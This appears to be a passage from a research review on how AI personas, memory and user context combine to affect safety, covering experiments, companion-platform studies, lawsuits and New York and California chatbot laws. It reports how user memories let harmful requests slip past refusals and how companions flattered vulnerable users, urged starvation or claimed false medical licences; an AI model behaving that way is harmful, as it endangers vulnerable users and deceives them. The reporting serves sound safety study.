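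The researchers also tested something like a trait by making the emergency physician "bold" or "cautious". On the 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT, the cautious physician chose emergency care in 72% of cases and the bold one in 69%. On MedGemma the order flipped, with 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one. The traits had equally inconsistent effects on the ratio of patients sent to emergency care needlessly to patients wrongly kept away from it. Caution raised that ratio from 0.01 to 0.14 on the large HuatuoGPT, but on MedGemma boldness raised it from 0.53 to 0.73.

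A provider therefore cannot assume that adding "cautious" to a medical persona makes it safer. Abdullahi and colleagues tested the bold and cautious styles only on the physician persona, so it remains unknown whether boldness is worse in a doctor than in a nurse or a general assistant.

They also examined advice to patients, using 466 questions designed to draw out harmful medical answers. Three AI judges on average ranked the medical roles as safer than the assistant or no persona, though they seldom agreed about individual answers. Three clinicians, all co-authors, preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the safety comparisons about which they felt at least 50% confident. Some topics were exceptions. On questions about unlicensed medical practice, for example, one large model gave safer and more helpful answers without a persona than as a physician. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that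 a professional role can cause overconfidence, which would matter most where the right answer is to send the user to someone qualified.

### Memories that fit the request

The best evidence of an interaction in unsafe response rates concerns the assistant's memory. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared five models with and without access to harmless memories of a user's life, such as hobbies, work and plans. They sent both versions the same 750 harmful requests, using five memory systems and ten fictional users. Each memory system retrieved three memories per request.

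Memory made every model less safe on average. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 14.5% of the requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%. Guo and colleagues report the increases in relative terms, ranging from 15.8% (a rise from 23.1% to 26.8%) to 243.7% (DeepSeek's rise from 9.0% to 30.9%).

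The increase varied widely by subject. On DeepSeek, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to between 20% and 40% for self-harm requests, and from 2% to between 11% and 20% for medical requests. For hate speech, it started at 23% and rose by only 6 to 18 points. Each subject had 100 requests, so a baseline of 1% is a single unsafe answer and the exact ratios are unreliable. But a rise of 20 points or more is very unlikely to be due to chance.

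To find out why, the researchers added harmless conversations about irritability, depression, illness, money problems or loneliness to the users' histories, one theme at a time. The rate of unsafe responses rose mainly where the theme matched the request, as money problems match a request about fraud. Elsewhere it stayed level or fell. The effect of a memory therefore depends on what the user asks, which means the two interact. This result is based on two fictional users per theme.

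Another test used nearly the same four groups as the invented example. Guo and colleagues had a model write 1,986 harmful requests tailored to each user's life, for instance by mentioning a trip or a purchase. Without memory, these requests drew about as many unsafe answers as generic ones, so the phrasing alone had almost no effect. With memory, they drew far more than the generic requests did. The rate rose most for a user who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and least for one who mostly discussed daily routines. Each user had a different set of requests, which may explain part of that difference.

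Guo and colleagues call the mechanism "intent legitimation", meaning that personal details supply an innocent explanation for a request the model would otherwise refuse. In their example, a model with a user's hiking trips in its memory treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and answered in detail. They also found that memories shifted one small model's activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones.

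They also tried adding a reminder not to let personal information justify an unsafe request. With one memory system, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 28.7% to 19.6%, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. But the same model's rate without any memory was 23.1%, so the reminder must have made the model more cautious in general as well as undoing the effect of memory. The test cannot separate these two effects.

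The assistant's character stayed the same throughout the study, and the prompt's personality field described the user. The study shows that two parts of the context, memory and request, can be worse together than apart, but not that either one makes a warm or blunt persona more dangerous. A combination guardrail that checks only the persona would miss this effect.

### How much the task matters

Other evidence seems to make personas less important. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), which Bai and colleagues cite in their review of earlier work, found that the framing of a task explains several times more of a model's behaviour than its persona does. The study used three text games with the same structure but different stories, in which the model investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a jewel theft at a mansion. In each game, the model could read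 documents, talk to characters, run tests or move between locations.

Three models played the games under ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough" or "prefers learning through conversation", in 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in reading, talking and testing than the persona did. Models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. Reading tended to go with success in the computer story, but talking in the medical story and testing in the crime story tended to go with worse results for two of the three models.

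This comparison doesn't refute the case for combination guardrails. Its result depends on how different the stories and the personas were, and the personas were mild learning styles, none of them callous or manipulative. It also compares average effects, and a factor's average effect can be small even when it has strong but opposite effects in different settings, as the emergency physician did.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results point to a strong interaction between persona and context. Within a single story, the personas mattered a great deal. In the disease game, one model's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the same persona led to different behaviour in a different story. When the researchers trained a program to recognise the personas from behaviour in one story and tested it on another, it was right 10.4% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from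 guessing. A safety test of a persona in one kind of task may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in another, although the study measured choices in a game with nothing harmful at stake.

The personas that did carry over between stories tended to have descriptions that translated directly into actions. When the researchers rewrote "conversation and discussion" in abstract language about shared understanding, the persona's consistency between stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01, where 1 means the same pattern in every story. But counting action words was not enough to predict which personas would carry over. One persona whose description had none was among the most consistent, because its habit of skimming and moving on was distinctive in every game.

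Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast with more at stake. They wrote each chair twice, as rules of conduct and as a description of personality. No rule told the autocratic chair to ignore the warning signs the neurologist raised, but under the rules it failed to address 72% of them, compared with 50% for a chair without a persona. With only the personality description, the autocratic chair left 50% unaddressed, the same as the chair without a persona, even though the description said it tended to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. It still hurried, choosing immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs.

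This suggests that "never mention risks" may be more dangerous in a persona than "careless", and that its effects may be more likely to persist when the task changes. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither tested ordinary users' personas, so this still needs to be checked with safety tests.

### The missing experiment

The studies give direct evidence that a professional role can help in one medical setting and hurt in another, and that memories can raise the rate of unsafe responses most when they fit the request. Neither interaction involves a trait. Experiments on traits show that the setting changes how a trait appears in conversation and what it leads a model to do in a game, but they don't show that the setting changes how much harm the trait causes. The brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor is still a plausible example of a risky combination, but none of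 these studies tests it.

Testing whether the combination is riskier than its parts would take eight groups, one for each combination of three factors. The assistant would be brutally honest or have its default manner, would act as a counsellor or a general assistant, and would talk to an adult with no sign of illness or a 15-year-old who shows signs of an eating disorder. Researchers would calculate how much more risk brutal honesty adds in a counsellor than in a general assistant, do this separately for the teenager and the adult, and subtract the adult's result from the teenager's. A positive difference would mean that the harsh counsellor is more dangerous for the teenager than the factors predict singly or in pairs.

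The experiment needs several safeguards for its result to be trustworthy. Every prompt should call the model an AI assistant, because dropping that identity may itself weaken refusals. Each trait needs several wordings, some with adjectives and some with concrete instructions. The conversations should run for many turns and use simulated users, since nobody should expose real patients to the harsh version. Clinicians who do not know which persona they are reading should grade the harm. The researchers should also count how often each version withholds help from a user who needs it. They should choose the scale for measuring the interaction in advance and repeat the experiment on several current models.

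Detecting a three-way interaction takes sixteen times as many conversations as detecting a main effect of the same size, because with eight equal groups the variance of the estimate is 64σ²/*N* for the interaction and 4σ²/*N* for the main effect. A large provider could run that many for a few combinations it already suspects, but not for every combination of trait, role and context that its users might create.

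## What has gone wrong on platforms where users choose or build characters?

Companion platforms offer characters such as therapists, bullies and jealous husbands to anyone who searches for them. Researchers have catalogued these characters and tested a few of them with simulated vulnerable users. Families and state governments have sued over what some characters allegedly said. Reports on those lawsuits describe settlements and pending claims, but no finding that a character caused a user's harm.

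### What people build

Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected just over 3 million public characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Their program started with the creators featured on the home page, moved on to everyone those creators followed, and so on through more than 1.2 million accounts. It saved at most five random characters from each account. This method, called snowball sampling, favours popular and active creators and misses private characters.

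The study analysed 2.1 million English greetings, which set the opening scene, because most creators write little else about their characters. Only 33% of the characters had a long description, and only 4% had the longer definition.

Much of the site is fan fiction. Lee and Joseph, with help from three language models, used names to identify characters from existing stories, games and celebrity culture. When they required a full name or at least two names from the same fandom, 25.5% of characters qualified. Counting any matching name raised the share to 53.8%. The second figure includes some false matches, but name matching also missed many characters. Human annotators recognised a fandom in half of a small sample of characters with no matching names.

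A clustering program then sorted the greetings by theme, with the names masked. School crushes were the most popular kind of romance. Other greetings gave the user an arranged marriage to a mafia boss, or a boyfriend who cheats, argues or turns aggressive. Therapy bots were among the 15 themes with the most interactions. Some bots claim outright to be therapists and invite users to discuss serious problems, including self-harm. In another theme, someone catches the user self-harming and comforts them.

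Lee and Joseph don't say how many greetings involved self-harm, and human annotators agreed with the theme the program assigned for only 69% of the greetings they checked. The figures for individual characters are more reliable. A character called "Psychologist" had 197 million interactions, the ninth most in the collection, and "Alice the Bully" had 259 million. About 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the total, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions, so a provider could cover most interactions by reviewing a small share of the characters.

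Kieserman and colleagues scraped a larger set of 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. They coded the 1,468 most popular characters and a random sample of 1,000, and read 2,078 Reddit posts from user communities. Many people wanted intimate role-play, typically with a young man who holds power over the user's character, and a substantial number of these characters involved violence or an unequal relationship. Others wanted open-ended fantasy stories. The greetings that Lee and Joseph collected show a similar imbalance. Annotators judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of their responses and more powerful in 16.8%.

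The domineering romantic partner, which looks like an obvious high-risk combination, is a stock character in romance novels and one of Character.AI's main attractions. Some Reddit users complained that characters pushed sex or violence too far, while others wanted more. They also disagreed about whether the platform, the creator or the user was responsible for unwanted replies. The keyword filter that let through the "pedophile" bot checks for slurs and profanity, so it cannot detect whether a relationship is dangerous.

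### Simulated users in distress

Both studies cover what creators wrote, which is only a rough guide to how a character will treat someone in distress. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested how AI companions respond in conversation. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, play nine vulnerable users. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online movement of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The paper calls these simulated users "personas". A clinical psychologist selected their descriptions from several drafts.

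Each simulated user first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, because these apps may behave differently with a new account. The user then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Four were specific to the user's group, such as a vow to skip meals, and five were common to all groups, such as a sexual role-play in which the user introduces a knife. The five groups together covered 25 different scenarios. On Replika, the researchers set the companion to boyfriend or girlfriend mode.

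GPT-5 judged each reply in light of the scenario and the user's message. It marked a reply harmful if it encouraged or normalised something dangerous, reinforced a harmful belief or undermined safety. The unsafe response rate was 15.2% across 1,674 replies on Replika and 35.7% across 1,586 on Character.AI.

Nearly all of Replika's harmful replies supported or echoed the user, as did 91% of its replies overall, so hostility caused little of this harm. When a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised its support "no matter what". In the four eating-disorder scenarios, between 44% and 63% of its replies were harmful. In the scenario where depressed users withdrew from other people, the rate was 47%, and one reply told the user that she needed nobody else. Yet Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Its safeguards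 may detect talk of suicide better than they detect isolation or self-starvation.

Li and colleagues tested mostly malicious requests and found that high agreeableness was one of the safer traits. But Juneja and Lomidze's results suggest that agreeableness can be dangerous when the user is the person at risk, though they did not vary the companion's traits.

The judge's reliability is uncertain. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' own for 86.8% of 250 Replika exchanges, but if about 15% of replies are harmful, labeling every reply harmless would also be right about 85% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with their own labels for Character.AI. The yes-or-no scheme also gives a slightly careless reassurance the same label as an invitation to self-harm.

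The 35.7% rate comes from only two characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Juneja and Lomidze chose them as neutral companions and avoided characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which could have inflated the rate. The figure therefore applies to fairly ordinary romantic characters talking to users in serious trouble, in scenarios designed to bring up dangerous subjects. It is not the rate for all conversations on the platform. Openly toxic characters might do worse with the same users, although some users may find a cruel character easier to dismiss than an affectionate one.

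Leaving out the toxic characters was reasonable for a comparison with Replika, but it removed the test most relevant to a combination guardrail. If the same nine users had also talked to "Toxic Girlfriend", the difference in harmful replies would have suggested how much harm a toxic trait adds to a romantic role. The study also had no healthy users and no characters outside romance, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the user's condition. The gap between the two platforms does not show that a choice of characters makes a service more dangerous, since the platforms may also differ in their models and filters.

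### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits concern real conversations, but each complaint contains only the plaintiffs' account. The table shows the combination of trait, role and user that they allege in each of four sets of cases.

| Case | Alleged trait | Alleged role | User's circumstances | Who chose the persona? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google, October 2024 | Intimate and sexual | Romantic partner, also posing as a psychotherapist | Boy of 14 with thoughts of self-harm | Apparently the user | Settled in January 2026 |
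| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | Cruel, encouraging self-harm | Unclear | People worried about their weight or considering self-harm, some of them children | Unclear | Pending in October 2026 |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI, May 2026 | Deceptive about credentials | Psychiatrist | Investigator describing symptoms of depression | Another user built it and the investigator selected it | Pending in August 2026 |
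| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | Agreeable and engaging | Friend | Children and other vulnerable people | OpenAI, as the default | Pending in December 2026 |

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had talked to several characters on the platform, mostly "Dany", which imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI* reports Garcia's testimony to Congress that the companion engaged in sexual role-play and claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. Her suit alleged that the relationship drew her son away from his family and that the platform responded inadequately when he spoke of self-harm. According to court documents cited in Duffy's (2026) *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*,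 the character encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death.

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle the case, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The settlements neither confirm nor refute the allegations, because defendants may settle either because they expect to lose or to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial. Neither Duffy nor CBS News describes the characters in the other four cases, so their reports don't show whether the same combination recurred.

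Kentucky's allegations most closely resemble the example of the brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor. The state's attorney general sued in January 2026 and later released passages left out of the public version of the complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that in conversations from 2025, one character called a user worried about their weight "a whale" and recommended starving for a week or two, and another suggested new places to cut to a user considering self-harm. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour when he tested the platform before writing the October 2026 article.

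The circumstances of these conversations are still unclear, including which characters were involved. If the user chose a character deliberately written as a bully, the abuse came from that trait, and a rule could keep the character away from people at risk. If an ordinary companion character produced the abuse, the problem was the model's general behaviour, and restricting personas would do little to prevent it. The original chat logs and character definitions could show which happened.

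The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a law that lets the state stop unlicensed medical practice without showing that anyone was harmed. A state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and selected "Emilie", whose description began "Doctor of psychiatry". He told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression, asked whether he wanted to book an assessment, and later claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence. The state says the licence number it gave is invalid.

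The description quoted in the complaint presents the character as a psychiatrist but doesn't include the false claim to a licence. The character made that claim only when the investigator asked about Pennsylvania. A check of the description could therefore have identified the psychiatrist role, but only monitoring the conversation would have caught the false claim. The character drew the state's attention without having a harsh or manipulative trait.

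Character.AI told Engadget that its user-created characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). The company argues that users who know they are reading fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026). Pennsylvania's lawsuit was still pending on 18 August 2026 (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*, 2026).

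"Emilie" had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April 2026, which is few for such a character. Thubron reports in *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint* that consumer and mental health groups had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission about a Character.AI bot that called itself a licensed therapist and had exchanged 46 million messages. Texas has also investigated the platform over bots that pose as mental health professionals. The complaint and the investigation concern what the characters claimed to be, and neither is a finding that a user came to harm.

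The suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT's default character. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They argue that this design leads it to reinforce delusions, give harmful medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Iowa's attorney general also alleges that ChatGPT presents itself as a friend, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

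If the states are right, an assistant's default manner can be dangerous for a vulnerable user who never opened the personality settings. A rule that restricted only customised personas would not cover that combination. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

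### What young users gain

Some young users also say they benefit from the same kinds of characters. Lee and Joseph cite web traffic estimates that more than half of Character.AI's users are 24 or younger. They also cite earlier studies of Replika, including one on students, in which users reported better wellbeing, better relationships with other people and relief from suicidal thoughts. Kieserman and colleagues review other research that found chatbots can help people practise social skills, give them emotional support and let them explore their sexuality. Some users value being able to confide without fear of judgement.

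Some greetings on Character.AI let a user rehearse coming out as transgender, and others cast the user as an autistic person whose partner comforts them during a meltdown. Lee and Joseph suggest that such characters support people through stigmatised experiences they may have nowhere else to discuss. Because they studied only the greetings, they could not test whether the support helps. But a provider that blocked every character involving therapy or self-harm would remove scenes that some users seek out for comfort.

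### Did the characters cause the harm?

Because users choose which characters they talk to, it is hard to tell whether the characters caused the reported benefits or the alleged harms. Someone who already self-harms may be more likely to start a scene about it. If that person later gets worse, the character may have contributed, made no difference, or slowed the decline. Lee and Joseph cite a study of companion users in which longer sessions were associated with more loneliness among people who wanted real friendships, and with less loneliness among those who cared less about them. This association does not show whether the loneliness or the long sessions came first.

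The number of deaths among users is also weak evidence without a comparison group. If, hypothetically, 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, Character.AI's 20 million or so users would have about 2,000 such deaths a year even if the platform had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to a character shortly before they died. To show that the platform raises the risk, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

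Chat logs are better evidence about an individual case. They can show whether the user mentioned self-harm before the character did, whether the character discouraged them from seeking help, and how the conversation changed. A reply that urges someone to starve is a failure whatever happens afterwards. But the logs can't show what the user would have done without the character, and lawyers select the worst passages.

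The simulated conversations avoid self-selection because the researchers decided which user talked to which character. They are good evidence that companions sometimes answer vulnerable people dangerously. However, simulated users cannot be harmed, so the study cannot measure how often a dangerous reply leads to an injury. Court cases involve real injuries, but their cause is in dispute.

Self-selection also matters for prevention. If people in crisis seek out therapist characters, a larger share of those characters' users will be vulnerable than on the platform as a whole. This makes it harder to prove that the characters cause distress, but it also makes a bad reply more likely to reach someone it can hurt. A provider could therefore reasonably hold a therapist character to a higher standard, even if the character had not caused anyone's illness.

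Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 may allow a better test. Researchers could compare users who were just under 18 at the time with users who had just turned 18. The two groups should differ mainly in their access to the characters. Teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app would reduce that difference, and the study would need health data as well as the platform's records. Those records may soon have a new owner, because Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began to seek a buyer under court supervision, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

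## Which combinations do laws and company rules already restrict?

In 2025 and 2026, New York, California and Illinois passed laws on what a chatbot may claim to be and how it may behave towards children, and several providers tightened their own rules. Most of these rules prohibit a particular role or trait with certain users or for certain tasks.

A law or company rule restricts a combination if changing one part would make the rest acceptable. For example, a rule may prohibit a simulated girlfriend for a 15-year-old but allow one for an adult. Other rules keep children off a product whatever its persona, ban an activity for everyone, or require warnings without restricting personas. The table sorts the main rules into these groups.

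| Rule | What it restricts | With which user or task | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 48 | Personal, professional and authority roles, flattery and ten other features | Under-18s, and anyone whose age is unchecked | Combination | Signed 28 October 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
| New York Article 47 | Companions without a suicide protocol and reminders that they are not human | All users | Duties | In force since 5 November 2025 |
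| California SB 243 | Companions without a suicide protocol, or that could pass for human without a notice | All users | Duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Simulated romance, claims of sentience, excessive praise and 11 other behaviours | Under-18s | Combination | Signed 10 September 2026, mostly operative from 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 867 | Chatbots in toys | Toys for under-16s | Age limit | Signed September 2026, lasts four years |
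| California AB 489 | Implying that a licensed human is answering | Health advice | Combination | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy from anyone but a licensed professional | All clients | Ban on an activity | In force since 1 August 2025 |
| China's measures on human-like services | Imitating a relative (in the December 2025 draft) | Older users | Combination | Measures in force since 15 July 2026 |
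| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerability | Cases of significant harm | Ban based on harm | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| US GUARD Act | AI companions | Under-18s | Age limit | Bill, introduced October 2025 |
| OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Immersive romantic role-play, among others | Users aged 13 to 17 | Combination | Added December 2025 |
| Anthropic's constitution | Leaving out suggestions of professional help | Users who show signs of risk | Combination | Published January 2026 |
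| Character.AI's age rule | Open-ended chat | Under-18s | Age limit | Announced October 2025, for 25 November |
| Meta's age rule | AI characters | Teenagers | Age limit | Announced January 2026 |

Most existing restrictions depend on the user's age or on whether the task is health-related. None applies to a particular trait in a particular role, so the rules treat a brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor the same as a gentle one. Lawmakers have restricted flattery more directly than any other trait, but only towards minors. Juneja and Lomidze's simulations give some support to the focus on flattery, because nearly all the harmful replies they found on Replika supported or echoed the user.

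### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 48 of New York's General Business Law on 28 October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The New York State Senate's text of the bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 features that providers may not offer to minors.

Four of the 12 features concern what the assistant appears to be. It may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. It may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that it is an authority figure to them. It may not deceive minors about being a machine without feelings. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

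Another four restrictions cover how the assistant interacts with users. It may not present anything as its personal opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks. It may not flatter the user, and it may not ask about the user's emotions beyond what a direct reply requires. It also may not pursue engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails.

One restriction bars the assistant from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Guo and colleagues' experiments on memory support some limit of this kind, but the memories they tested included hobbies, work and plans. It isn't clear how much of that counts as "personal to the user".

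The last three cover content that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; content that encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help; and sexually explicit material.

Formally, all 12 items are combinations, because Article 48 lets providers offer the same features to adults. The user's age matters most for the items on roles and manner. Millions of adults enjoy a fictional boyfriend or a chatbot with opinions, and the law doesn't restrict either for them. Promoting suicide is dangerous at any age, so that item works more like an ordinary ban, though it covers only minors.

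The role rule is very broad. A 15-year-old could not have the brutally honest eating-disorder counsellor, or even a kind one, because both imply a professional relationship. The rule would also cover a character who plays her teacher, coach or older sister, and most of the fan fiction on Character.AI, where the characters are usually people with feelings. In The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, Hochul described the aim more narrowly, as ending minors' access to chatbots that pretend to be friends, boyfriends and girlfriends.

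### Who has to prove their age

Article 48 sets two conditions for offering any of the 12 features. The provider must not know that the user is a minor, and it must have used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. A provider that never checks users' ages can't meet the second condition. An adult in New York who declines an age check should therefore get the same restricted assistant as a child.

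The approved methods will come from rules under Article 45, the state's law on addictive social media feeds. Until those rules take effect, providers must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. They may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be under 18. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either requires no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

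The law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps such as Replika, because it defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts tools used solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A general assistant that a pupil uses only for homework isn't exempt, because it can. The law also exempts tools that businesses use internally.

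Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48, as the law firm Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026) points out. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a companion that flirted with 1,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $25 million if a court counted one violation per child, and much more if it counted each message.

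Critics say the law leaves important words undefined. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

### New York's earlier companion law

Article 47, which took effect a year earlier, applies to users of all ages and bans no persona. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires the provider to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, where it is required only once a day, and at least every three hours in a long interaction.

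Article 47 covers products based on a combination of features. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) counts a system as an AI companion only if it simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier interactions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A calendar that only remembers the user's preferences or a survey that only asks how they feel is therefore not a companion.

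Of these three features, Article 48 forbids unprompted emotional questions with minors and restricts memory. In 2025 the state required companions to carry warnings, and from 2027 it will bar providers from offering minors much of what makes the product a companion.

### How California's rules differ

California also started with warnings. Its legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed as SB 243 on 13 October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The provider must have a suicide protocol for all users and disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users it knows to be minors, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually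 explicit images or directly encouraging sexual conduct. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, hours after signing SB 243, as reported in CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064, which quotes his veto message, the bill would have barred providers from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable of certain actions", such as encouraging self-harm. A language model can produce almost any text if users push it hard enough, so few providers could have met that standard, and the bill would likely have amounted to a ban on companions for minors.

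California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires providers that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 chatbot behaviours towards them. Its main part is known as Adam's Law, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. If a well-tested chatbot flatters a child once, the provider has not necessarily broken the law. New York's wording is stricter because it covers design features that generate a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction.

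Six of the 14 behaviours bear directly on personas. The chatbot may not:

- express or simulate romantic interest in the child;
- claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion;
- claim to understand the child through a special or unique relationship;
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- use excessive praise that is disproportionate to the context;
- try to diagnose or treat the child's health, unless it is a regulated medical device designed for the purpose.

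The other eight cover encouraging harm, such as self-harm, disordered eating or violence, along with sexual content, advertising and pressure to spend money. They also forbid the chatbot to discourage the child from taking breaks or seeking help, or to help the child bypass parental controls.

California's list restricts conduct more often than roles. It doesn't include strict maths teachers or football coaches, though either could count as an authority figure in New York. California's rule on flattery combines that trait with the user's age and the occasion, so the same warm praise could be proportionate for a child's first finished novel but excessive for a shopping list. New York forbids flattering minors on any occasion.

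Whether the brutally honest counsellor is lawful in California depends on what it does. It would breach the rule on disordered eating if it encouraged a 15-year-old to skip meals, and the rule on health care if it tried to treat her. A blunt remark about her weight that did neither could still hurt her, but it would not match any of the 14 behaviours.

California gives parents a role that New York doesn't. By default, the chatbot must not carry memories of past conversations into new ones or send push notifications, and it must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day. A parent with a linked account can change these settings. Providers have some flexibility on memory for users aged 16 and over if they have controls to keep it from weakening safety measures. Parents cannot waive the 14 behaviours, so a father cannot authorise a simulated girlfriend for his son.

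Providers in California must either determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. Providers that exclude children must still check ages and publish a description of how they do it.

### Looking for combinations that nobody has listed

SB 1119's risk assessment requirement could reach combinations the bill doesn't list. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, a provider that admits children must assess the chatbot's design, configuration and operation for foreseeable harms to them, then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so a platform with millions of user-made characters may not have to assess each one separately. A provider could test bluntness in several roles and restrict it only in those where it proved dangerous.

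What this covers depends on the definition of harm. Physical harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable. Psychological harm must also be severe, and is judged by its effect on "a reasonable child", so distress that a persona causes only in children who already have an eating disorder might not count. Starvation is a foreseeable physical harm when a harsh counsellor talks to a child with anorexia, so the definition probably covers that example. It less clearly covers purely emotional harm to unusually vulnerable children.

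Independent auditors will start checking providers' compliance by January 2029, though companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue have until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over most of the duties, including the 14 behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

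For the first six months of 2027, California may have neither SB 243's break reminders for known minors nor the new limits on romance and flattery in SB 1119 (Adam's Law). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with its own. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements become operative only on 1 July. The law's text gives no later date for deleting the old duties. The suicide protocol and the notice for users who might be misled continue throughout.

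Newsom also signed SB 867, a blunter measure in the same package. It imposes a four-year ban on making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The ban applies whatever the toy's persona, so it covers a teddy bear that recites the alphabet as well as one that claims to love its owner.

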